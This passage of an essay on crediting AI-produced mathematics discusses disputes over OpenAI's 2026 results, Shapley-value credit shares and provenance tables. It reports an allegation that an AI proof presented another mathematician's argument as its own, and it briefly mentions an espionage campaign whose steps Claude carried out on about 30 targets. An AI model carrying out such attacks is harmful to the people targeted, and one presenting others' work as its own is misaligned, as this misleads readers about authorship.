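The ten results OpenAI published in summer 2026 provoked complaints of this kind, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. One result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces with a thousand or more dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said the AI had committed research misconduct by presenting as its own an argument from his 2016 paper with a collaborator, on which the proof depended.

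Another result showed that at least one group is not sofic, which roughly means that simpler groups cannot approximate it well. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the step "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, but he faulted the company's publicity. OpenAI later corrected its announcement, which had said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The company told the magazine that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper.

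Neither complaint shows that the AI contributed nothing. Combining two papers in a way their authors had not is real work, and Thom evidently thought so.

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, led to a harder dispute in September. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the dispute concerned unpublished research by outside mathematicians, and raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for such work. One of the mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster, had used OpenAI's programming agent Codex. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the company's statement that his prompts over the previous two months could not have influenced its system in any way, including through training. Buckmaster attributed much of his success to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and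 Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

If OpenAI is right, Buckmaster's prompts earn him no share of the credit for its proof, though he may still deserve credit for finding similar ideas independently. Outsiders would need OpenAI's training and access records to check. Readers can separately investigate how much the proof draws on published work by comparing it with the earlier papers.

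Adding third parties to a Shapley calculation is easy, but it changes everyone's share. If an operator, an AI and the author of an earlier theorem were all indispensable, only the last to join would add anything. Each is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third. Including the theorem's author therefore lowers the AI's share from 50 percent to 33. Counting the operator's team as two indispensable people would lower it again, to 25. The list of contributors could go back as far as Euclid, and each indispensable addition would reduce the AI's share further.

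Mathematicians already have a workable rule for where to stop crediting earlier work. They cite the specific ideas a proof depends on and leave out what every specialist knows. A provenance table could follow the same rule by adding a column for the earlier source of each idea.

For the espionage campaign, the goal is "human", the choice among outputs is "shared" and the actions are "AI", because the operators mostly approved steps that Claude carried out. There were attempts on about 30 targets, and the number of unreported interventions is unknown. For the Chowla-sets paper, the goal is "human", and both the choice among outputs and the actions are "shared". The numbers of attempts and unreported interventions are unknown.
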